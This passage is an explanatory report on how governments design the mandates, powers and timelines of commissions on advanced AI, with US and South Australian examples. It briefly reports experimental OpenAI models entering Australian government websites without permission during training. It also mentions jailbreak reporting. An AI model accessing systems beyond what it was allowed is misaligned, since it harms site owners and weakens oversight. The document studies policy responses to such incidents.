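# Designing the mandate and timeline of government commissions on advanced AI

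## What a government commission is and how its charter works

A government commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to study a question or an event. Its members gather evidence, write a report and disband. They cannot carry out their own recommendations, which ministers, presidents and legislators are free to ignore. Commissions have investigated terrorist attacks and financial crises and reviewed antitrust law and veterans' benefits, and in 2026 several governments turned to them for advice on advanced AI. The more a government asks of a commission, the longer the work takes. This old problem is more serious for AI commissions because the technology may change, or the political chance to act on their advice may pass, before they report.

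A commission's charter is the legal document that creates it. The charter may be a statute, an executive order, a legislative resolution or, in Commonwealth countries, letters patent, a formal instrument issued by the monarch's representative. The mandate, which Commonwealth governments call the terms of reference, is the part of the charter that sets out what the commission must study and produce.

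A body's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a commission. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, for example, is a regulator, which is permanent and has continuing powers of its own. A standing advisory council only gives advice, as a commission does, but has no final report to deliver and no fixed end. One example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which a 2023 executive order extended for another two years, along with three dozen other committees. A legislative committee consists of elected politicians, who usually have continuing responsibility for a field and help write its laws.

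American law does not define a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as a temporary, independent body that Congress establishes and whose role is advisory or commemorative. Members of Congress must choose at least some of its members, and it must report to Congress. The report counts 174 such bodies between 1989 and 2025, the vast majority concerned with policy and the rest commemorative. It acknowledges that the count involves judgment calls. For instance, it excludes a temporary Committee on Levee Safety, which Congress authorized in 2007 but whose members the executive branch and the states selected.

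### The main legal forms

| Form | Who creates it | Who appoints the members | Can it compel evidence? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission (US) | Congress, by statute | Members of Congress, wholly or in part | Rarely | Congress, and usually the president as well |
| Presidential commission or task force (US) | The president, by executive order or other directive | The president | Only if Congress grants the power | The president |
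| Royal commission or statutory inquiry | The executive | The executive | Yes | The government |
| Parliamentary select committee | One or both houses, by resolution | The houses, from among their own members | Usually, through the powers of the parent house | The house or houses that created it |

Congress rarely gives commissions the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus 2022) found only 12 commissions with this power among the roughly 170 since 1989. One likely reason is that commissioners are often private citizens, whom voters can't vote out for abusing it. Congress has sometimes granted a limited version of the power. The National Gambling Impact Study Commission, for example, could subpoena documents but not testimony. Most commissions can ask federal agencies for information,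 and a statute may require the agencies to supply it, but a commission without subpoena power may have no recourse if an agency refuses.

A president can set up a group without a statute and can appoint either outside experts or serving officials to it. In this report, a task force is a temporary group made up mainly of serving officials or legislators, whatever its official title. In the United States, an advisory group with even one outside member is normally subject to legal rules that don't apply to a group made up entirely of federal officials.

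Royal commissions have the strongest powers of the four. According to *What is a royal commission?* in the Law Handbook, a South Australian legal guide for the public, commissioners can compel witnesses and documents, and people who refuse risk a fine or prison. Commissioners need not follow the courts' rules of evidence. They cannot go beyond their terms of reference, find anyone guilty or award compensation, but they can refer evidence of a crime to the police. The government decides to hold the inquiry, and the Governor-General, or a state's Governor, then issues the letters patent. In January 2026, for example, the Governor-General created the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, whose *Terms of reference* included matters that a separate review of the police and intelligence agencies was already considering. Several states then issued their own instruments for the same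 inquiry. In Britain, ministers can set up a statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can also compel evidence.

A select committee is a legislative committee, but it does much the same job as a commission because it is temporary, has one subject and finishes with a report. Its members are politicians, and the parent house can change its terms at short notice. In March 2024, the Australian Senate created one on the adoption of AI, with a report due by 19 September. Two days before that date, senators moved the deadline to 26 November, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. The committee had formal powers but still did not get all the answers it wanted. In its report, it complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" about large AI models, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Australia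 Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

### The parts of a charter

Letters patent can be short because a standing law already gives a royal commission its powers. An American statute has to set up the whole commission itself, so the parts of a charter are easier to see there. They come in a fairly standard order, and the examples below are from Straus.

The establishment clause, often a single sentence, creates the commission and sometimes specifies which branch of government it belongs to. If Congress doesn't specify the branch, it may depend on who appointed most of the commission's members.

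The mandate specifies what the commission must study and produce. Congress gave the Antitrust Modernization Commission four general duties, the first of which was to examine whether the antitrust laws needed modernizing. It required the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the role of 22 specific factors in the downturn.

Membership provisions set how many people serve, who picks them and what qualifications they need. Congressional commissions have had from 5 to 33 members, and leaders of both parties usually share the appointments. The powers section specifies whether the members can hold hearings, demand records, sign contracts or accept gifts.

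A charter's staff provisions usually let the commission hire a director and other employees outside the ordinary civil-service rules and borrow officials from agencies. Congress sometimes limits such loans, as when it barred the Human Space Flight Independent Investigation Commission from borrowing staff from NASA, the agency with the most obvious stake in its findings. The funding clause sets how much the commission may spend and where the money comes from. Costs have ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, depending mainly on the number of paid staff and how long they work. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, was among the more expensive, with about 75 full-time staff.

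Reporting provisions set what the commission delivers, to whom and by when. They can also set how many members must approve a recommendation. A commission on the future of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, could recommend only what 11 of its 17 members approved. Some charters also require draft legislation to go with the recommendations, or an interim report of findings or advice before the final report.

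The last item is the termination date, when the commission ceases to exist. Congress often ties it to the final report, so a late report delays the closure. For example, congressional leaders and the president had 60 days from enactment to appoint the members of the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, who had to meet within 30 days of the appointment of a majority. The final report was due 15 months after that first meeting, and the commission closed 60 days after delivering it. If each step took the full time allowed, the commission would close about 20 months after enactment.

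### The American rules on openness and balance

A drafter in Washington must also take into account the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). Congress passed it in 1972 out of concern that bodies advising the executive branch had multiplied and followed no consistent or public rules. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 such bodies in the 2023 fiscal year, of which statutes required 58 percent and presidential directives only 3 percent.

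The law is now the chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) of the U.S. Code. It covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, provided at least one member is not a federal officer or employee. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and there must be safeguards against improper influence by special interests or the appointing official. Meetings must be announced in advance and open to the public, who may also file statements. The president or the agency head can close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, but must give the reasons in writing. A federal official must chair or attend every meeting and can adjourn it. The committee expires after two years unless the president or the agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise.

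Before its first meeting, a covered committee must also file what the act calls a charter, which is a narrower document than the charter described above. It lists the committee's objectives, duties, expected cost, meeting schedule and the time it needs. The committee must file it even when a statute or executive order has already created the committee.

The balance rule is looser than it sounds. When an agency sets up a committee on its own authority, it must submit a plan showing how it will choose among people with different interests in the subject. For a committee ordered by the president or Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, balance is assessed while the founding document is being drafted. So in practice, a president drafting an executive order is the first to judge whether the committee will be balanced.

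The act does not apply at all to groups made up entirely of federal officials, committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, or subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. For congressional commissions, coverage may depend on which branch makes most of the appointments and which receives the report, and Congress often settles the matter in the statute. For example, it exempted a commission on weapons of mass destruction from FACA but imposed some similar duties of its own. The people who write an American commission's charter therefore largely decide how much of its work the public sees.

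### Finding out what happened and advising what to do

A government can ask a commission to establish the facts of an event, including who did what and why it went wrong, or to advise on policy. Congress asked the 9/11 Commission for both the "facts and causes" of the attacks and recommendations for preventing more of them.

A commission needs different tools to investigate past events than to give policy advice. In an investigation, much of the evidence already exists, but the people who hold it often don't want to release it. Subpoenas help, as do lawyers who can question witnesses and public hearings where others can challenge the testimony. The Law Handbook warns that evidence given to a royal commissioner in private may carry less weight because nobody can test it properly. Policy advice depends more on forecasts and on choices between competing interests. A commission can't subpoena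 a document that shows how an AI licensing system would work five years from now, so its members' expertise and the range of interests they understand probably matter more than their legal powers.

American commissions fit this pattern only loosely. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had subpoena power and the Antitrust Modernization Commission did not, as expected. But Congress also gave subpoena power to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose job was to devise a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks.

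Advice can also become outdated if conditions change during drafting, while a sound account of a past event remains sound. And a commission asked only for advice may be unable to give any until it learns what has been happening inside particular companies, which is a common situation with AI.

### Frontier AI and the bodies studying it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. These companies train and test their models privately, so governments depend heavily on what the companies notice and then choose or are required to disclose. For example, experimental OpenAI models entered Australian government websites without permission during training, and the company took several months to identify the problem and inform the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which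 relays ABC News reporting.

Five bodies have taken up advanced AI in quite different legal forms:

- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a congressional commission, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2021.
- The Super Intelligence Force is a group under four serving US officials that answers to the president and his chief of staff; Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force* reported its launch in October 2026.
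- South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence has three commissioners and is due to report in mid-2027, according to the South Australian Government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026).
- Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dates from a resolution of both houses of the federal parliament on 20 August 2026, as Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) note in *From patchwork to playbook*.
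- The AI for Good Global Commission is an international body under the UN and its telecommunications agency, with Salesforce's chief executive and Rwanda's president as co-chairs, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

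## Deciding whether to create a commission and who should create it

A government can already get advice on AI from its civil servants, regulators and legislative committees, so a commission is worth creating only if it can do something they can't.

### What supporters and critics argue

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of commissions argue that legislators and their staff may know too little about a complex subject, while a commission can recruit specialists and let them concentrate on a single problem. A commission can also study a subject as a whole when the legislature has divided it among several committees, as Congress has with AI.

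The other arguments for creating a commission are political. Most congressional commissions are bipartisan or nonpartisan, so opponents find it harder to dismiss their findings as partisan. Members can look for compromises in private, and those who don't stand for election can recommend unpopular policies. Prominent members also attract press coverage that an ordinary committee might not get.

Military base closures are the classic case of a commission succeeding. Legislators broadly agreed that protecting every base was a bad result, but each wanted to keep their own local base open. Five times, Congress had a commission draw up a list of closures. Usually, once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. Few commissions have comparable power. The example is also a poor guide to AI, where legislators still disagree about the goal.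 With base closures, they agreed on the goal and needed help only in deciding who would bear the losses.

Critics reply that commissions help politicians avoid responsibility. A legislator who votes for one can claim to have dealt with a controversial subject without taking a position on it, then share the credit if the report is popular and blame the commission if it isn't. Policymakers also have an excuse to delay action while the commission works. Commissioners don't answer to voters, may meet in private, and spend public money on reports that, in the critics' view, Congress mostly ignores.

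### Whether commissions change policy

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama tested whether commission reports are ignored, as many people in Washington assume, by studying all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Barack Obama voiced similar skepticism during the 2008 presidential campaign, when he called John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis "the oldest Washington stunt in the book".

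Tama measured commissions' influence in two ways, which Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) describe in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of his book. He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked commissioners, their staff and government officials to rate each commission's impact on policy from one to five. He interviewed 209 people in all. The median commission scored 2.95. A 1992 panel on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61.

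Tama found that commissions had more effect if a crisis (a disaster or a government scandal) had prompted them, if the executive branch had created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. He explained this mainly by timing and agreement. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular only for a while, so it helps that a president can appoint a panel faster than Congress can. A narrow question is easier to agree on, and a unanimous report carries far more weight than a split one. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the think tank FDD, cites Tama's work as showing that about half of the recommendations from executive commissions created in a crisis were implemented, while about 31 percent of those from commissions without a crisis were fully adopted.

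Those figures are well above zero, so commission reports do not, as a general rule, just gather dust. An older study by Thomas Wolanin, which Tama cites, supports this. It traced the government's response to 99 commissions and found that the government acted on at least one important recommendation from about half of them. That is a lenient test, since one recommendation is enough to pass it.

There are reasons to be cautious about Tama's rankings. Some scores are based on only two interviews, and the median is six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed out that a terrorism commission led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations over the next year and a half. A 1990s commission on the intelligence agencies scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with several quiet but useful reforms. He had worked for that commission, so he isn't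 a neutral judge, but the Bremer score is still odd. Tama also counted a recommendation as a success once the government adopted it, even if officials carried it out badly or it did no good. Amy Zegart applied a stricter test to intelligence commissions of the 1990s and found that most of their proposals led to nothing.

Governments often change policy after a disaster even without a commission, so Tama's statistics can't fully separate the commission's effect from that of the crisis. His case studies address this problem best. In 2004 President George W. Bush created a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman to examine why the intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraqi weapons. It proposed merging several FBI divisions into a national security service. The FBI's director opposed the merger, but Bush overruled him. Officials, including a senior one at the FBI, told Tama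 that the reorganization would not have happened without the report. This suggests that a commission helps determine which reform a government adopts after a crisis, even if the crisis may already have made some reform likely.

The rules also have large exceptions. The 9/11 Commission had a broad mandate and Congress created it, yet it scored highest of all. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had a broad mandate, a congressional charter and no crisis behind it. According to FDD, the government had implemented 58 percent of its 82 original recommendations, at least in part, within two years. FDD hosts the commission's successor project and has an interest in its reputation, and counting partial implementation raises the figure. The record is still impressive, though FDD attributes it partly to luck, because in 2019 neither party had a fixed position on cybersecurity.

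An AI commission would not have that advantage. The president has rejected calls for new AI regulation, and many Democrats campaigned on it. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group, spent more than $8 million to defeat one candidate who had written an AI safety law. It is also unclear whether AI counts as a crisis in Tama's sense. There has been plenty of public pressure and some alarming incidents, but no disaster on the scale that opened the way for the 9/11 Commission's reforms. Tama's sample also contains only national security panels. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he acknowledges that this may limit his conclusions about other panels, though he expects the pattern to hold.

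Cost is the weakest objection to creating a commission, since those in Tama's sample cost an average of just $3 million. Expertise is a weaker argument for one than supporters suppose. Tama argues that most commissions influence policy through their political credibility, meaning their independence, stature and bipartisan membership, and much less through their specialized knowledge. AI could be a partial exception, because legislators may need a commission to explain what the companies are doing. But a panel of brilliant engineers who all favoured the same policy would probably persuade only the people who already agreed with them.

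A report that fails at first may succeed later. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) recounts how a commission warned in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil and got almost no attention. After the attacks that September, Congress used the commission's main proposal as the basis for the Department of Homeland Security. An AI report can also be taken up later, but its technical chapters will go out of date faster than a plan for reorganizing departments.

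### Whether leaders use commissions to avoid blame

Short-term politics often influences whether governments create commissions. *Reflection in the shadow of blame* (2010) found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity strongly influenced whether British governments appointed an inquiry after a public crisis. The Robb-Silberman Commission fits this pattern. Bush created it within days of damaging testimony, in an election year, and left his White House's use of the intelligence out of its mandate.

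Commissions created for bad motives can still be useful. Tama points out that panels formed to deflect pressure tended to cause more reform than panels formed to change policy, because the pressure was still there when they reported. Presidents also can't control outsiders once they have appointed them. The commission Lyndon Johnson set up after the 1967 Detroit riots embarrassed him with a report implying that his social programs weren't working.

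This defence works only for commissions with independent members. Officials who serve at the president's pleasure are much less likely to embarrass him.

### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

The American body now furthest along is made up largely of senior officials. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named for the term he prefers to AI, on 4 October 2026, days after meeting AI executives at the White House. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express) quotes his post, which said that the group would keep America in the lead, look after Americans' interests and make their lives better. The group must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and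 Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, among the members.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter there. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) identifies the advisers as the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Their report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends; and the control of AI models and accountability for them. Stan counts the 120 days for the Force's own report from the adoption of the charter, which would make it due on 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would make it due on 1 February.

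The Force's question is formally open, but the president has already ruled out some of the answers. He has backed a voluntary framework with outside safety audits and stronger internal controls at the companies instead of new rules, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan relays from Bloomberg. Officials in that position can plan for threats and improve the voluntary system, but they would find it awkward to conclude that it isn't enough.

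The main advantage of this design for the White House is speed. The Force met 11 days after it was announced. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff, told FDD that "a shocking number of commissions" take 12 to 18 months to do what should be the first two months' work.

It also gains access and the ability to act. The members run departments that already hold intelligence on AI and deal with the companies. One of the Force's leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The leaders have also warned the companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". An ordinary commission could recommend such a system but could not set one up while still writing its report.

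The Force's drawback is that it lacks independence. Tama's finding that executive commissions do better doesn't favour the Force, because he counted a panel only if it included at least one private citizen. He also attributed the influence of commissions to independence and bipartisanship, and a group of one president's senior officials can offer neither. The science advisers' report could help if it is frank and the White House publishes it, but they too advise the president.

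A presidential task force and its policies are also less durable, because the president or his successor can end them as easily as they were created. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight after returning to office. Anything more permanent needs a statute, and from January 2027 that means persuading a Democratic Congress, which has little reason to defer to a report by Trump's own officials.

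### The dispute over a committee in Congress

Congress is also debating a body of its own. After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI and asked both candidates for Senate Democratic leader for a "day one plan for responsible regulation". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that he complained too little had happened since a Senate working group took up the subject three years earlier. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. The working group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards.

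One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee, with members from both houses, arguing that AI affects so many areas of life. The winner, Chuck Schumer, has not taken a position, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. His spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

Those committee heads are the main obstacle. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chair, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who is likely to chair the health, education and labor committee, did not endorse the idea either. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a select panel.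 Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.

House committee leaders have an interest in keeping AI within their committees' jurisdiction. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the House science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities. Jim Himes of the House Intelligence Committee protested in November when the committee's chairman kept it out of interviews with the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. He argued that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how companies had evaded export controls, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

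The chairs' case has merit because they already have staff, relationships with agencies and the authority to write bills, which a new committee would spend its first months acquiring. If the new committee had no power to draft legislation, its proposals would go to the same chairs, who might by then resent it. The argument for a new committee is that the existing arrangement has achieved little in three years, though the chairs could fairly answer that Republicans led both houses for the last two.

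Temporary groups in Congress have also proved fragile. The House had a bipartisan AI task force in 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene it, as MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports. Democrats then created a commission of their own members in December 2025. Jeffries said its purpose was to produce a framework "so that Congress can act", but critics immediately attacked several members' financial and political ties to the technology industry. A single-party panel has trouble achieving the credibility that Tama found so important, and these complaints added to the difficulty.

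A select or joint committee would at least have members from both parties, but they would be sitting politicians, who can gain publicity by breaking with their colleagues. Tama gives this as one reason why the 2010 commission on the federal debt failed to agree. Twelve of its 18 members were serving legislators, and only 11 members approved the final proposals. By contrast, more than two-thirds of the national security panels he studied were unanimous.

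A committee would probably be better at investigating than at building consensus. A paper published by Brookings (2016) on the 100 most significant congressional and presidential investigations of government failures between 1945 and 2012 concluded that divided government "is not the enemy of investigations done right". Passing legislation is harder because Trump can veto it.

The veto also helps explain why Democrats are discussing a committee and not a commission of outside experts. The two houses can create a committee on their own, but a congressional commission needs a statute, which the president would have to sign unless two-thirds of each house overrode his veto. Yet a commission of outsiders is closer to the design that Tama's evidence best supports, which is a panel that the president appoints quickly, with respected members of both parties and a narrow question. The White House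 has so far moved quickly but without the independence such a panel would have.

### Studying and regulating at the same time

People who think the danger is urgent may see a commission as a way of putting off regulation. The day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that the Democrats' agenda for "Day 1" should be regulation, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Congress passed no major safeguards after the Senate working group's report, which gives the critics' view some support.

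But it's hard to blame the study for that. Congress could have legislated while the working group met and in the two years after it reported, but it lacked a majority willing to act and a president willing to sign. A commission doesn't suspend a legislature's powers, and policy work sometimes continues alongside a study. The Super Intelligence Force is setting up incident reporting before it has decided what the government's role should be. While the committee dispute continues, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI to help build new models. South Australia's government has promised that its royal commission will not delay regulation.

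Once a commission exists, officials may answer every proposal with "wait for the report." The government can make this harder by stating, in the charter or on the day it creates the commission, that nothing in the charter postpones any bill, rule or enforcement action, and that no agency may use the pending report as a reason to miss a legal deadline. It could also list the measures it will pursue in the meantime, with a date and a responsible official for each.

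Incident reporting should be a top priority among the measures a government adopts while the commission is still working. It would be useful under almost any final recommendations, and it would give the commission evidence it might otherwise struggle to get. Licensing rules for AI companies are a harder case because a bad system could be difficult to undo. The government could use the charter to ask the commission to review any rules adopted in the meantime, so that those early decisions aren't treated as final.

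None of this can force a legislature to vote, and a charter clause can't stop a president from vetoing a bill. A government that wants to delay will find another excuse. But if ministers publish a list with dates, journalists and opponents can check it long before the commission reports. Legislators who already agree on a measure and have the votes can pass it without a commission's approval.

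## Writing the mandate

Commissioners may spend months arguing over their subject if their mandate is loosely worded, but a mandate that is too narrow may leave them unable to pursue relevant evidence. South Australia's government faced most of the choices involved in writing a mandate when it set the terms of reference for its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence in 2026.

### The South Australian terms of reference

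Premier Peter Malinauskas announced the commission on 10 August 2026, the day after he returned from meetings with OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. The commissioners started work on 1 October and must report by 1 July 2027, nine months later. The government expects the inquiry to cost up to A$3 million, according to Information Age.

The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who led Australia's national workplace tribunal for more than a decade. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and has worked with OpenAI. Christopher Manning is a Stanford computer scientist and, according to the South Australian Government, one of the world's most cited researchers on how computers process human language.

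The law firm Piper Alderman, in a summary of the terms on Mondaq, lists seven subjects:

- how AI can raise productivity, innovation and economic growth
- how the state can gain the social benefits of AI while protecting people from its risks
- which policies, laws and regulations would encourage safe and responsible AI
- jobs and workplace practices, including ways to soften the effects on employment
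- how schools, vocational training and universities should adapt
- how AI could simplify regulation for local businesses
- the opportunities and risks of using AI in public services, including health

The commissioners must also consider the effects of AI on trust, civic life and democracy, as The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) reports. They may not take up matters that belong mainly to the federal government, including national security and cybersecurity, the stability of financial markets, critical national infrastructure, and copyright and other intellectual property. Data centres are also out of scope, which caused an argument.

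The subjects that remain cover much of what a state government does. Before the terms came out, the AI researcher Toby Walsh had warned that the inquiry was broad and its timetable tight. He told Syron, in *Australia is getting its first major inquiry into AI*, that the government would need "some very carefully crafted terms of reference" if it wanted focused recommendations quickly. He probably had narrower terms in mind than these seven subjects.

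### Topics or questions

Governments like lists of topics because they are easy to agree on. Each minister or interest group gets an item, and nobody has to say what the dispute is about. A list also leaves the commissioners free to find the real problem themselves, which is valuable when the drafters know little about the subject, as is often the case with AI.

The South Australian terms give no way to tell when the commissioners have finished. A chapter surveying the "opportunities and risks" of AI in hospitals would satisfy the terms even if it helped no one decide anything. *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that legal experts raised this worry in August, saying the inquiry's design would determine whether it produced practical rules or only general observations.

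A direct question is harder for a commission to evade. In 2022 Australia's federal government set up a royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used an automated calculation to demand money from welfare recipients, in many cases unlawfully. The commission's terms, quoted in barnoldlaw's legal blog post *Robodebt* (2022), required it to establish "who was responsible" for the scheme's design and implementation, so a failure to answer would have been obvious.

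Putting "how" in front of a topic doesn't make it a specific question. South Australia's Royal Commission into Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence had to examine "How South Australia can ensure best practice responses", and almost any sensible advice would count as an answer. Drafters can test a question by asking whether two well-informed people could give opposite answers and one of them turn out to be wrong.

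The public-services item on the South Australian list can be turned into a question that passes this test. Laina Chan, a barrister who runs a legal AI company, suggested to Mitchell that the inquiry examine where AI can safely assist experts and where human judgement must stay central. Applied to the state's own services, her idea might read:

> For which decisions in state agencies and public hospitals, if any, should South Australian law require a person to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it? What should the check involve, and what would it cost?

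The state runs these services and can change the relevant laws, so it could act on the answer. The commissioners would know to request a list of the systems in use, their error rates with and without a human check, and the staff time each check takes. Members of parliament could easily tell whether the report had answered the question.

But the narrower wording leaves out a good deal. A hospital might benefit most from AI in scheduling or record-keeping, where human review hardly matters, but the commissioners would have no duty to look there. They could also ignore what AI does to nurses' jobs, or whether agencies are coming to depend on one supplier. The question directs attention to human checking as a safeguard, but staff may stop checking carefully after seeing a system get things right a hundred times. The best solution is probably to keep the broad topic as the limit of the inquiry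 and add the question as the minimum the commissioners must answer.

### Baird's four questions for Congress

An American proposal from the same month consists entirely of questions. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called on Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make an initial report. Zoë Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and a former adviser to President Biden's commerce secretary. She wants the commission to include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers and other companies, public-interest representatives and independent experts. Congress would ask them, in summary:

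1. What is the federal government's role in AI, what capabilities does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
2. What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, government agencies and allied countries share information so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
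4. Which international alliances are most urgent?

These questions are much closer to decisions than the South Australian topics, but some are better than others. The question about information sharing is the best, because a commission could design a reporting system and Congress could write it into law. The question about the federal government's role is nearly as broad as the whole American debate on AI. The question about alliances is mostly a matter for the president, since Congress can fund or criticize negotiations with China but can't conduct them.

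To support her timetable, Baird cites a national security task force convened in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she formerly led. Within six months the task force had produced a blueprint for intelligence agencies to share information while protecting civil liberties. Agencies began to adopt the ideas, and the 9/11 Commission incorporated them over the next 20 months.

The blueprint is a good precedent for the information-sharing question but a weak one for all four questions together. It dealt with a single problem, and a private foundation could convene a group without waiting for a statute or for party leaders to pick members. Straus warns that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices for a congressional commission may take six months or more after enactment. Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to act by spring. If that date matters most, Congress could ask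 for the information-sharing design first and leave the other questions for a later report.

### How much to cover and what to leave out

Tama found that commissions with narrow mandates had more effect, which is one reason to narrow a mandate. Another is the range of problems AI raises. In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, Stephen King (2026) of the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, argues that policymakers can't treat AI as a single issue. He separates the problems of data centres, training models and using them, and adds that these problems differ across the economy. A drafter could limit the mandate to one of these stages, or to one sector such as health, and still give the commission plenty to do.

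The argument for a broad mandate is that the subjects affect each other. For example, advice on retraining workers depends on what colleges can teach and which jobs are disappearing. A commission confined to one subject may recommend something that causes problems in another. But a broad mandate takes longer to carry out, and nine months is a short time to cover seven subjects.

A government can also keep the mandate broad but exclude particular matters. It may do so because it has no legal power over them, because another body is already studying them, or because it fears what the commissioners would find. Unless the government gives its reason, the public can't tell which applies.

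South Australia handled data centres badly by leaving it unclear whether its royal commission would cover them. The Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence* listed five areas for the terms of reference, including AI infrastructure and its links to energy, water use and the electricity grid. Yet Premier Peter Malinauskas told reporters when he announced the inquiry that it would not look at data centres, according to Information Age's *South Australia announces AI royal commission*. He said that how society uses AI was "far more consequential than where a data centre gets built".

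Piper Alderman relied on the written version when it advised businesses in August, in a note on Mondaq (2026), to expect closer scrutiny of planning approvals and sustainability. When the terms came out and did not mention data centres, the firm called the subject "conspicuously absent" and the omission "somewhat at odds" with the government's earlier statements.

There was a reasonable case for leaving data centres out. A federal Senate committee had been studying them since May, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) page, and the prime minister planned to discuss uniform standards with state leaders. South Australia had its own data-centre strategy. The commissioners also had only A$3 million and nine months, so they needed to cover fewer subjects.

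On the other hand, a state has more direct control over planning and water than over the design of AI models. Data centres were also a local issue. InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026) reports that the company Firmus Technologies bought land in Tailem Bend and Port Augusta in May to build AI computing facilities. Tailem Bend residents complained that such proposals were appearing without consultation. CNA's *Australia data centre inquiry finds inadequate checks, stops short of moratorium* reports that a parliamentary inquiry in neighbouring New South Wales found in November that the approval process ignored the combined effect of many data centres on resources and infrastructure. South Australians may well have wanted to know whether their state's approval process had the same flaw.

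The exclusion was defensible, but the government should have explained it in the terms of reference. If it had stated in one sentence which body would deal with data centres instead, and when, it would have answered much of the criticism and told residents where to send their evidence.

### Past incidents and future policy

The South Australian government said it wanted policy solutions, not a legal inquiry into past events. It had taken the same approach in its royal commissions on early childhood education and domestic violence. Focusing on policy saves the time and legal work that assigning blame requires. The Robodebt commission, by contrast, had to examine a past scheme that had produced more than 400,000 debts the government had already promised to cancel or repay.

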